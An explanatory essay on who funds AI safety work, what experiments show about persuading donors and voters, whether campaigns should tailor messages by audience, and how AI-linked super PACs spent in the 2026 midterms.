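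### The funders of work on extreme AI risk

Campos and Schiff trace this kind of philanthropy to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, founded in 2000, whose lead donor was the investor Peter Thiel. In 2015, Elon Musk gave $10 million to the Future of Life Institute, another nonprofit concerned with advanced AI. Open Philanthropy began its AI program in 2016 and quickly became the main funder, with $330 million in grants by 2023.

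Many funders and applicants came from the same communities, the rationalists and the effective altruists. Rationalists try to improve their reasoning, often through calculation, and effective altruists try to do as much good as possible with their time and money. According to Campos and Schiff, people in these communities take the possibility of extinction seriously and judge a grant by its marginal impact. If ten other teams are pursuing an applicant's idea, for example, her work may add little, because one of them would probably have found the same results.

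People who reason about grants in the same way still disagree about what to fund. Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million. Critics say the grant helped OpenAI succeed and so sped up a dangerous technology. Defenders reply that OpenAI would have found the money elsewhere, so the grant hardly changed the pace of AI and may have given Open Philanthropy some influence over safety. Both sides judge the grant by its marginal impact, but they disagree about what would have happened without it, which nobody can observe.

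Funders can't settle such disputes by looking at results either. A conservation charity can count birds, but if humanity survives, nobody will know which grants helped. Campos and Schiff write that funders therefore rely on outside experts in narrow technical fields and on indirect signs of success, which depend on the funders' own theories about what makes AI dangerous.

An applicant who shares the funder's worry may still have to defend a theory of how to reduce the danger. For example, someone who wants to do safety research with an AI company needs to know whether the funder thinks such companies reduce the danger or add to it. The applicant may also have to show that the project won't do harm. Lightcone Infrastructure, an organization at the center of this community, closed one of its main programs partly because the program might have helped speed up AI development.

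Funding for AI safety has grown greatly since 2023. Coefficient Giving reports committing $168 million to technical AI safety, security and field-building in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and it expects to exceed $1 billion in 2026. In August 2026 alone it committed $352 million, more than it had committed to AI risk in all the years up to 2023. The table shows the five largest funders for 2026 in the *ai safety funder bulletin*.

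| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Full-time staff on AI safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400 million | $1 billion | 70 |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $350 million | 13 |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250 million | 2 |
| Macroscopic Ventures | $30 million | $100 million | 8 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $30 million | 8 |

Many of these figures are guesses. The forecast for Longview, for example, doubles its total for the first half of the year. But they show how concentrated the money is. Coefficient Giving accounts for more than half of the roughly $1.8 billion expected from all the funders in the digest, which together employ only about 110 full-time staff on AI safety. A group seeking a large grant is trying to persuade a few of those people, most of whom probably already think AI is dangerous.

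Campos and Schiff warn that relying on a few rich donors makes the movement vulnerable, and cite the scandal around Sam Bankman-Fried, whose cryptocurrency exchange collapsed in 2022. The donor base may now be widening. Berger (2026) reports in *2025 Letter from the CEO* that Coefficient Giving directed more than $200 million from donors other than Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation in 2025, across all causes, and says the AI boom seems likely to produce a surge of new philanthropy.

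New donors may not share the older ones' beliefs, so some may still need to hear why AI is dangerous. Established funders also differ in their priorities. Jaan Tallinn, the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main donor, wants to restrict AI through measures such as speed limits and off-switches. The OpenAI Foundation owns a large stake in OpenAI, and its work on AI risk focuses on biosecurity, cybersecurity, model safety and AI's effects on young people. A proposal to slow down AI companies fits Tallinn's priorities much better than the foundation's.

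Coefficient Giving's faster pace also affects what applicants should say. The foundation reports that its main limit is staff time, not money, so a short, clear proposal may help more than a dramatic one. It still rejects good proposals, but it encourages its strongest grantees to think bigger, so asking for as little as possible to seem frugal may be a mistake. The average grant in its program for training people and building organizations is around $300,000, according to UC Santa Cruz's *Open call*, while its largest AI safety grant was $160 million.

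### Does evidence of impact persuade ordinary donors?

Experiments on donations mostly involve small donors and causes other than AI. One of the largest tested whether people give more when they see evidence that a charity works. J-PAL's *Donor Response to Aid Effectiveness in a Direct Mail Fundraising Experiment* summarizes this study by the economists Dean Karlan and Daniel Wood with Freedom from Hunger, an American charity that supports small loans and business training for poor women. In 2007 and 2008, the charity sent fundraising letters to 21,643 recent donors. Some received a story about a person the charity had helped. Others received the same story, but its last paragraph instead said that rigorous scientific methods had shown the program to work.

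The evidence made no difference overall, but it had opposite effects on larger and smaller past donors. Among people who had previously given $100 or more, it raised the average gift by $12.98 from $92.17, or about 14%. Among people who had given less, it lowered the share who donated by 1.4 percentage points from 27.5%.

Karlan and Wood suggest that larger donors care more about what their money achieves, and that the analytical paragraph distracted smaller donors from the emotional story. That is plausible, but they didn't measure donors' motives, and people who give more may also differ in income, age or how closely they read letters. The "large" donors in this experiment gave about as much as a family spends on groceries in a week, so the result is weak evidence about people who give millions.

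A more recent experiment seems to contradict the result for small donors. In *Increasing the effectiveness of charitable giving with AI-generated persuasion*, 1,949 Americans divided $1 between their favorite charity and the Against Malaria Foundation, which is known for saving lives cheaply. Some then talked with a language model that argued for the malaria charity, others read a fixed message the model had written, and a control group had a conversation that didn't argue for it. Everyone then divided $1 again.

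The group that had the persuasive conversation gave 45.9% more to the malaria charity than the control group did, and the group that read the fixed message gave 28.7% more.

The two experiments may be compatible, because they asked people to make different decisions. Recipients of the letter could keep their money, while participants in the second experiment could only choose which charity got it. Evidence might change where people give without making them give more. The second decision is closer to a grantmaker's, because a foundation has already set its money aside and has to decide where to send it. But a grantmaker who misjudges a $10 million grant may have to explain it to colleagues for years, a risk that participants did not face when a machine tried to persuade them where to send a dollar.

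### Appeals to wealthy donors

Whillans, Caruso and Dunn tested matching the tone of an appeal to the audience's wealth. They expected wealthy people to respond to agency (pursuing one's own goals) and less wealthy people to communion (pursuing shared goals). Their three studies included more than 1,000 Americans and Canadians in total, according to Pacific Standard's *How to Convince the Rich to Donate Money*. Chicago Booth's *Why Charities Should Speak Differently to Rich and Poor* reports that wealthier people gave more after an appeal to agency, while less wealthy people said they were more willing to give after an appeal to communion.

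*Agentic appeals increase charitable giving in an affluent sample of donors* (Whillans and Dunn, 2018) then tested the idea on 12,316 graduates of an elite American business school. In December 2015, each graduate received two emails and a letter asking for donations. A random half read that "one person needs to come forward and take individual action", and the other half read that one community needed to come forward and support a common goal.

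| | Individual action | Common goal |
|---|---|---|
| Average gift, everyone contacted | $18.47 | $10.13 |
| Average gift, donors only | $431.70 | $270.30 |

The message about individual action raised 82% more money, but it didn't clearly make people more likely to give. Only about 4% of the graduates donated, so a few large gifts could have produced much of the difference. When Whillans and Dunn analyzed the donations on a scale that reduces the influence of large gifts, the difference was only just statistically significant (*P* = 0.048).

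The published figures are also not quite consistent. The article describes a sample with 500 donors and an average gift of $21.54 per graduate, which is higher than the average for either message. The analysis covers only 494 donors. If the other six explain the higher average, they gave nearly $90,000 in total, about half as much as everyone else combined. The result could then have depended on which message those six received.

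The experiment gives mixed support to the idea that rich people respond differently. The message about individual action worked about equally well in richer and poorer neighborhoods. It worked better among graduates who had given the school at least $6,653, but Whillans and Dunn describe that comparison as exploratory. Giving donors a real choice may be another way to appeal to agency. Whillans and Dunn cite an experiment with 32,174 alumni of an Ivy League university, in which the richest 5% gave $12.07 more on average when they could choose which of the university's priorities mattered most to them.

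### Lessons from climate fundraising

Climate charities are a closer comparison for AI safety groups than a business school is. In *Climate Donations Inspired by Evidence-Based Fundraising*, Ryba, Dry and Connell (2022) reviewed research on climate messages and charitable appeals. They found studies in which people gave more when a message included scientific information from experts or described a donation as doing good instead of undoing harm. The findings on stressing nearby consequences varied with the context.

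The researchers then combined eight features into three messages for a rainforest charity. They gave each of 70 Australian students 10 Australian dollars to keep or donate. The message they expected to work best stated how much carbon dioxide each dollar would avert, quoted an expert and described consequences in Australia that year. Students who read it gave $6.83 on average, compared with $5.83 and $5.59 for the other two messages.

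The gap of $1.24 between the best and worst messages has a 95% confidence interval of about −$0.90 to $3.40, so it could easily be chance. For 15 of the students, the money was hypothetical. Ryba and colleagues found that statistical significance depended on which model they used, and they call the experiment preliminary. Even a clear result couldn't have shown which of the eight features mattered. The review is therefore more useful as a list of ideas to test than as a guide to writing an AI fundraising letter.

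The Effective Altruism Forum post *most efficient message framing to promote charitable giving* describes a meta-analysis of 27 studies that found no significant difference in donations when messages stressed gains.

### Testing appeals to AI funders

None of these donation experiments tested appeals for an AI safety organization or measured the decisions of professional grantmakers. The closest record on AI risk is the AI Safety and Governance Fund's page on Manifund, which reports clicks on ads and a few donors' reasons for giving but doesn't compare appeals. A randomized test of AI safety appeals to donors or grantmakers may exist, but none is well known.

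Researchers could easily test ordinary donors by repeating the $1 experiment with an AI safety charity in place of the Against Malaria Foundation. They would randomly include or omit a paragraph about the danger and, separately, a paragraph about what an extra dollar would achieve. If people's answers typically vary by 30 cents around the average, about 1,800 participants would give an 80% chance of detecting a 4-cent effect of either paragraph.

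Grantmakers are harder to study because there are few of them, and fake proposals would waste staff time, which Coefficient Giving is short of. But a funder could run an experiment within a real call for proposals. The AI Safety Fund, which AI developers and philanthropists set up in 2023, chose one group of grantees from more than 100 proposals, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*.

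In a call of that size, every applicant could write one page on what would happen to the project without the grant. Two reviewers would score each proposal, but only one of them, chosen by coin toss, would see the page. If the gap between two reviewers' scores for the same proposal has a standard deviation of 2 points on a ten-point scale, 100 proposals would be enough to reliably detect an average effect of about 0.6 points. Both reviewers would then read the full application before making a final decision, so that no applicant is disadvantaged.

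An average effect of zero wouldn't prove that reviewers ignored the page, because reviewers who answer honestly should give a lower score to a project that someone else would have funded anyway. The researchers should also check whether the page changed which proposals ranked highest. In the next call, the funder could run the same test with a page about how dangerous AI is.

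## Whether to give each audience a different message

A funder may want to know what another grant would achieve, a legislator which bill to amend, and a voter why AI matters more than the price of food. It seems natural to write each of them a different message. But a campaign that warns parents about chatbots and legislators about extinction is making four assumptions:

- Parents and legislators respond differently to the same message.
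- The campaign knows how they differ.
- Parents who worry about chatbots will support laws that also reduce the risk of extinction.
- Neither audience will mind what the campaign tells the other.

In a 2026 essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, a tech founder argued for adapting messages to the audience. The founder takes catastrophic risk seriously and praises ControlAI for raising it in Parliament, but thinks campaigners should open conversations with the public by discussing harms close to home, such as data centers that push up electricity bills or chatbots that befriend children, rather than extinction. Under this plan, an organized public would then press politicians to act, and experts would turn that pressure into workable laws.

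The best evidence in the essay is a preregistered, randomized trial that Social Change Lab published in March 2026. In the trial, 3,467 British adults read about AI harms and then reported their willingness to act. On an index where environmental harms scored 100, job loss scored 58, relationship harms 38 and extinction 14. More than a quarter of the participants signed a real petition for AI regulation. The trial is better evidence than Seismic's ranking of messages because it compared how extinction and everyday harms affected action. But because the index sets the top score at 100, it doesn't show how many people each message moved. The trial also included no legislators, so it can't show that they respond differently.

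The founder also compares the roughly 300 people who came to the largest protest by PauseAI, which campaigns on extinction risk, with the more than 1,800 who signed a petition against one data center in a small Pennsylvania town. But signing a petition takes much less effort than joining a protest. In late 2025, more than 100,000 people signed an online statement that called for a ban on superintelligence and named extinction among its concerns.

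### Did concern about loss of control fall by half?

According to the essay, Seismic found that concern about losing control of AI fell from 67% to 36% in two years, despite more warnings about extinction. Seismic surveyed its 10,000 participants once, in June 2025, so the survey can't show a trend without an earlier one for comparison. The press release for Seismic Foundation's *On the Razor's Edge* (2025) doesn't list this fall. Trippenbach and colleagues, who cite the same report, write that concern about loss of control was steady at around 60% in various polls. In Verasight's *People worry AI could dominate humans*, 69% of 1,509 American adults were concerned about that prospect in mid-2025.

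Different ways of counting the answers could explain the figures in the essay. Verasight's 69% consists of 41% who were very or extremely concerned and 28% who were somewhat concerned. Someone who counted all three groups in one year but left out the "somewhat" group in another would see a fall of 28 points, almost as large as the essay's 31, even if nobody had changed their mind. This is only a guess, and the 36% may come from a different question. Until someone traces both figures to comparable questions, campaigners shouldn't cite the fall as a fact. Even if concern did fall, that wouldn't show that extinction warnings were the cause.

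### Comparing legislators with the public

Extinction messages came last in Seismic's test, while more than 100 British parliamentarians signed a statement containing the word "extinction". The two cases differ in almost every way, not just in audience, so they don't show that extinction messages persuade legislators but not the public.

| | Seismic's message test | ControlAI's briefings |
|---|---|---|
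| Audience | American adults | British parliamentarians |
| How they came to take part | Through online survey panels | By accepting a meeting |
| Message | Short texts on six themes | A conversation, usually with two ControlAI staff |
| Request | Pick the most and least compelling text | Support a statement in public |
| Result | Extinction ranked last | About half later signed |

Any of these differences could explain the results. Parliamentarians might also put extinction last if they ranked 18 short texts on a screen.

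Selection alone could make two equally receptive audiences look very different. Suppose 10% of voters and 10% of legislators would sign an extinction statement on first reading. A pollster asks 1,000 voters and finds that 10% will sign. A campaign invites 1,000 legislators to a meeting, and 30% of the willing ones accept, compared with 5% of the others. Of the 75 legislators who attend, 30 (40%) sign. Legislators now seem four times as receptive as voters, although both groups were equally willing to sign and the meetings changed nobody's mind.

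There is also little sign that responses within Parliament differ by party. García Martínez expected meetings with Conservative and Labour members to feel very different, but found that party mattered less than things such as a background in computer science, experience of problems that require countries or companies to cooperate, or a child who works in technology. This is one advocate's impression, and she met only people who had agreed to see her.

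To compare two audiences properly, researchers would send both the same texts with the same request. They could email the roughly 7,300 American state legislative offices and an equal number of voters, asking them to sign a petition. A random half of each group would get a warning about extinction, and the other half a warning about an everyday harm. If about 10% signed, the experiment could reliably detect a 3-point difference between offices and voters in how much the choice of warning changed the signing rate.

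### How well campaigns know their audiences

Even if audiences respond differently, a campaign needs to know how their responses differ. Seismic's segments don't show this. In other political experiments, the gains from tailoring ranged from substantial to none.

Researchers don't yet agree on which harms work best in messages to the public as a whole. Jobs came first in Seismic's American test but well behind environmental harms in Social Change Lab's British trial. Americans and Britons may respond differently, or people may find a message about jobs compelling without acting on it.

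Audiences' views also change. In a 2026 Gallup poll, 47% of Americans aged 18 to 29 said that AI does more harm than good, up from 36% a year earlier. Social Change Lab noticed more anger about child safety in written answers during a scandal over sexualized images made with Grok, xAI's chatbot. Its founder concludes that campaigns should test messages continuously. That would help a large organization, but it would take up most of a small one's budget.

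### Salience and support for a law

The founder and Trippenbach and colleagues both argue that everyday harms can make AI a more salient issue. They reason that lobbyists have the most influence over policies that few voters are watching. The political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page studied nearly 1,800 policy questions and found that average Americans' preferences had almost no independent effect on what the government did. The founder thinks this changes when an issue starts to decide elections.

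A campaign can make AI a higher priority for voters without building support for a particular law. Suppose 70% of voters want mandatory tests for advanced AI, but only 5% rank AI among their top issues. A campaign about electricity bills could raise that 5% to 20% without changing support for the tests. Politicians would feel more pressure to act on AI, but mostly from people who want cheaper electricity. Another campaign could raise support for the tests to 75% without making anyone care more about AI.

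Americans may be more likely to support AI regulation than to see it as a pressing issue. ScienceBlog's *Most Americans Think AI Will Make Their Lives Worse* describes a survey in which even among those who expected AI to be very good for the country, 43% thought the government had done too little to regulate it.

Two reports on the November 2026 midterm elections differ on how much AI mattered to voters, but both can be true. Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For 'Leading The Future'* cites an exit poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centers "crucial" or "a major factor" in their decision. A few days before the vote, HR NEWS (2026) reported in *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* that voters did not yet rank AI high among the issues that decide their votes. Voters who call AI a major factor may still rank other issues above it, and the exit poll also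 combined AI with data centers.

Voters' anger did produce policy. Forty-three cities voted to restrict data centers, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. Such limits might slow AI development a little if enough cities adopt them, but they don't require anyone to test a model before release. Trippenbach and colleagues warned about this kind of narrow remedy.

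The founder's best example of a broader remedy is Britain's Online Safety Act. Molly Russell, a 14-year-old, died in 2017 after seeing large amounts of content about self-harm, and her father campaigned for stricter rules. The law that followed gave a regulator wide powers over online platforms, and ministers have since extended it. California is a weaker example. In 2025, its legislature passed a law on companion chatbots and another that makes the largest AI developers publish how they manage catastrophic risks. The two laws show that a legislature can address both kinds of harm in one session, but not that concern about chatbots led to the second law.

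Most of the founder's examples are successes, though the essay acknowledges that years of public anger over shootings in the United States have not produced strict federal gun laws. To estimate how often outrage over one harm leads to broad regulation, researchers would have to list cases of outrage first and then check what happened. For now, concern about chatbots could plausibly lead to laws against catastrophic risk, but a campaign can't count on it. It would do better to ask worried parents from the beginning to support the tests or audits it wants.

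### The case for one message

García Martínez gives campaigners the opposite advice: "Don't make arguments others can't repeat." She argues that an advocate who changes the message to please a listener gives up the chance to convince that person of the real problem, and will lose their trust once the inconsistency becomes obvious. She considers honesty an obligation as well as an advantage, so a test showing that dishonesty wins more votes wouldn't change her mind.

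ControlAI also has a practical reason to be consistent, because it relies on supporters to introduce it to their colleagues and speak in debates. If it had told a Conservative that the campaign was about national security and a Labour member that it was about workers' rights, the two would discover when they compared notes that they had signed up for different things.

García Martínez would change a minor point after a little criticism, but wants much more evidence before changing a core message. That is why ControlAI kept the word "extinction" when its first advisers objected. She is right that a handful of opinions is weak evidence, but an advocate who follows this rule could also ignore good evidence against a favorite message. Running a randomized test would be better than waiting for more criticism.

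ControlAI's statement asked for binding regulation, and the organization now wants to prohibit superintelligence for the foreseeable future. Asking for more as people learn more isn't dishonest, but ControlAI would mislead people if it counted everyone who signed the statement as a supporter of a ban.

It is less clear whether audiences punish inconsistency. In experiments published in 2013, the political scientists Eitan Hersh and Brian Schaffner found that voters rarely preferred appeals aimed at their own group to general ones. Voters who saw an appeal meant for another group penalized the candidate enough to cancel the benefit of targeting. These experiments tested messages that reached the wrong people, which isn't quite the same as one organization telling two audiences different things.

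One reader replied to the founder's essay that extinction risk is massively overblown, and that they would not join a movement focused only on extinction but would join one about already visible harms. The best reason to lead with everyday harms is to reach people like this. They would also have the most reason to feel deceived if they joined and then learned that the organizers cared mainly about extinction.

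Researchers could measure that reaction by giving everyone the same leaflet about chatbots. A randomly chosen third would read nothing else, another third would learn that the group behind it also warns legislators about extinction, and the rest would learn that the group tells legislators that chatbots are a minor issue. With about 4,700 people, the experiment could reliably detect a 5-point difference in support between any two conditions. It would show whether people object to a change of emphasis or only to a contradiction.

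### When a frame informs and when it misleads

The founder's advice and ControlAI's rule conflict less than they seem. A leaflet for parents could start with chatbots and a memo for legislators could start with loss of control, as long as both mention each harm and make the same claims about it. Anyone could then repeat either message to anyone else. García Martínez herself chooses explanations and examples to suit the person she is talking to.

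A campaign would break her rule if it changed the claim itself, for example by putting the chance of extinction at 10% in one leaflet and calling extinction almost certain in another. It would also break the rule by telling parents that a law is meant to protect children while telling funders that children are only a way to get it passed.

A frame informs people when it points them to something true and relevant and leaves them with a more accurate picture, and it misleads them when it leaves them with a false belief, even if every sentence is true. For example, Trippenbach and colleagues recommend vivid stories of real harm, such as a teenager's suicide after conversations with a chatbot. This recommendation relies on the availability heuristic, people's tendency to judge how common something is by how easily they think of an example. Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge that such stories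 can make a harm seem more common than it is, but consider them useful regardless of how common the harm is.

A campaign can tell the story honestly by adding how often such deaths occur, or by saying that nobody knows. Warnings about extinction need similar context. "Nobel Prize winners have warned of extinction from AI" is true, but some readers will conclude that most experts expect it. The median machine learning researcher put the chance of such outcomes at 5%. Adding that figure might make the message less persuasive, but it would correct the false impression.

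Leaving out a campaign's wider aims is harder to judge, since no leaflet can list them all. Trippenbach and colleagues want campaigns to link each everyday harm openly to the case for general AI regulation, which is honest if the link is real. A campaign that is unsure about a leaflet could show it to the other audience. Parents who read the memo for legislators may be surprised that the group also worries about extinction, but they shouldn't find that it misled them about what the law does.

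### When the other side answers

Most experiments on AI messages show people one side of the argument, but in politics opponents reply. The political scientists Dennis Chong and James Druckman call this competitive framing. In their theory, a frame changes an opinion in up to three steps. People must already understand the consideration it raises, the frame must bring that consideration to mind, and anyone who stops to evaluate it must find it relevant and convincing. Hearing both sides makes people more likely to evaluate it, so weak arguments should do worse.

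In experiments published in 2007, Chong and Druckman tested how different combinations of strong and weak arguments affected people's opinions of a proposal to limit urban growth. The strong argument for the proposal was that it would preserve open space, and the strong argument against it was that it would raise housing costs. When people read strong arguments on both sides, the effects largely canceled out. A strong argument had more influence than a weak one even when people read the weak one more often, and a weak argument could backfire when it appeared beside a strong opposing one. In later experiments, when the two sides' messages came days or weeks apart, many people gave more weight to the one they had read last.

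A campaign should therefore choose the message that does best after its opponents have answered. The invented figures below show how many percentage points two warnings add to support for an AI law.

| Warning | Shown alone | Shown with an industry ad |
|---|---|---|
| AI will destroy jobs | +6 | +1 |
| AI agents broke into a company | +4 | +3 |

The warning about jobs would do best in an ordinary message test. But the industry can answer it by promising new jobs, and has no equally good answer to a documented break-in, so the warning about the break-in does better once the industry's ads are running. Adding an industry ad to the message test would cost little and would show this change.

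### AI money in the 2026 midterms

The 2026 midterms looked like a natural test of competing messages about AI. Leading the Future, which opposes regulations that it thinks would constrain innovation, had raised $125 million from OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, his wife, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and its founders. Public First Action, which wants stricter safety rules, had received $40 million from Anthropic. Both funded super PACs, political committees that can raise unlimited sums for their own election advertising.

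*Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026), an analysis for the investigative group Bellingcat of more than 300 online video ad campaigns, found that the ads often didn't mention AI. One committee funded by Leading the Future praised a Utah Democrat who "fought back against MAGA", while another promoted a Texas Republican as a "MAGA warrior". Public First's committees also ran ads for and against Trump, depending on the audience.

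This is an extreme case of adapting the message, and it has little to do with framing AI. An ad about MAGA may elect a friendly candidate, but it can't make voters care more about AI or support a particular law. The case also doesn't show whether voters punish inconsistency, because few people would have seen both sets of ads and Bellingcat published its findings one day before the election.

The results look impressive for both sides until one asks which races they chose. The table uses NDTV Profit's figures.

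| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Spending on the midterms | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Candidates who won | 41 of 48, with two races not yet called | 10 of 17 |

Many of Leading the Future's candidates held safe seats. If 40 of the 48 had a 97.5% chance of winning without help and the other eight had a 25% chance, the network could expect 41 winners even if its ads had no effect. Daily Caller News Foundation, citing WIRED, reports that most of the network's candidates in competitive races lost. Stan (2026) reports in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that most Republicans backed by AI super PACs lost, so Stan's count must leave out many of the safe seats.

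The losses don't show that the ads failed either. Leading the Future spent more than $4.1 million on Darline Graham, a Republican who lost a Senate race in South Carolina with 46.5% of the vote. Her share might have been lower or higher without the ads. In a New York primary in June, Leading the Future spent $8 million against Alex Bores, who had written the state's AI safety law, and Public First spent $15 million for him. Bores lost, but voters also had other reasons for their choice. Nobody appears to have published an estimate of how many votes any of these ads changed. A network could have made one by withholding its online ads from a random half of a state's ZIP codes and comparing the results.

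The networks changed their approach during the year. According to Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, they did so after a backlash from both parties' voters. By Sledge's figures, reported in HR NEWS, the two largest networks put $50.7 million into primaries, but only 5% of their direct spending went to contested general-election races. UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost* instead attributes the change to Leading the Future's belief that money worked better in primaries, where it could make candidates known and influence their views on AI. Field experiments support the view that money is less effective in general elections, but the backlash may have mattered as well.

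Legislators may have been the more important audience for the spending. Leading the Future's critics say it wanted members of Congress to see what happens to people like Bores. NDTV Profit quotes Alex Jacquez, a former adviser to President Biden, as saying that members will fear being at odds with voters more than they fear the industry's money.

The money also did not guarantee that candidates would side with the network's funders. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on ads for Byron Donalds, who won the race for governor of Florida and came out in favor of state AI rules that the funders oppose. Ben McAdams, the Utah Democrat in the network's anti-MAGA ad, also won. He then called for federal guardrails and said AI could cure cancer but "could also destroy our kids".
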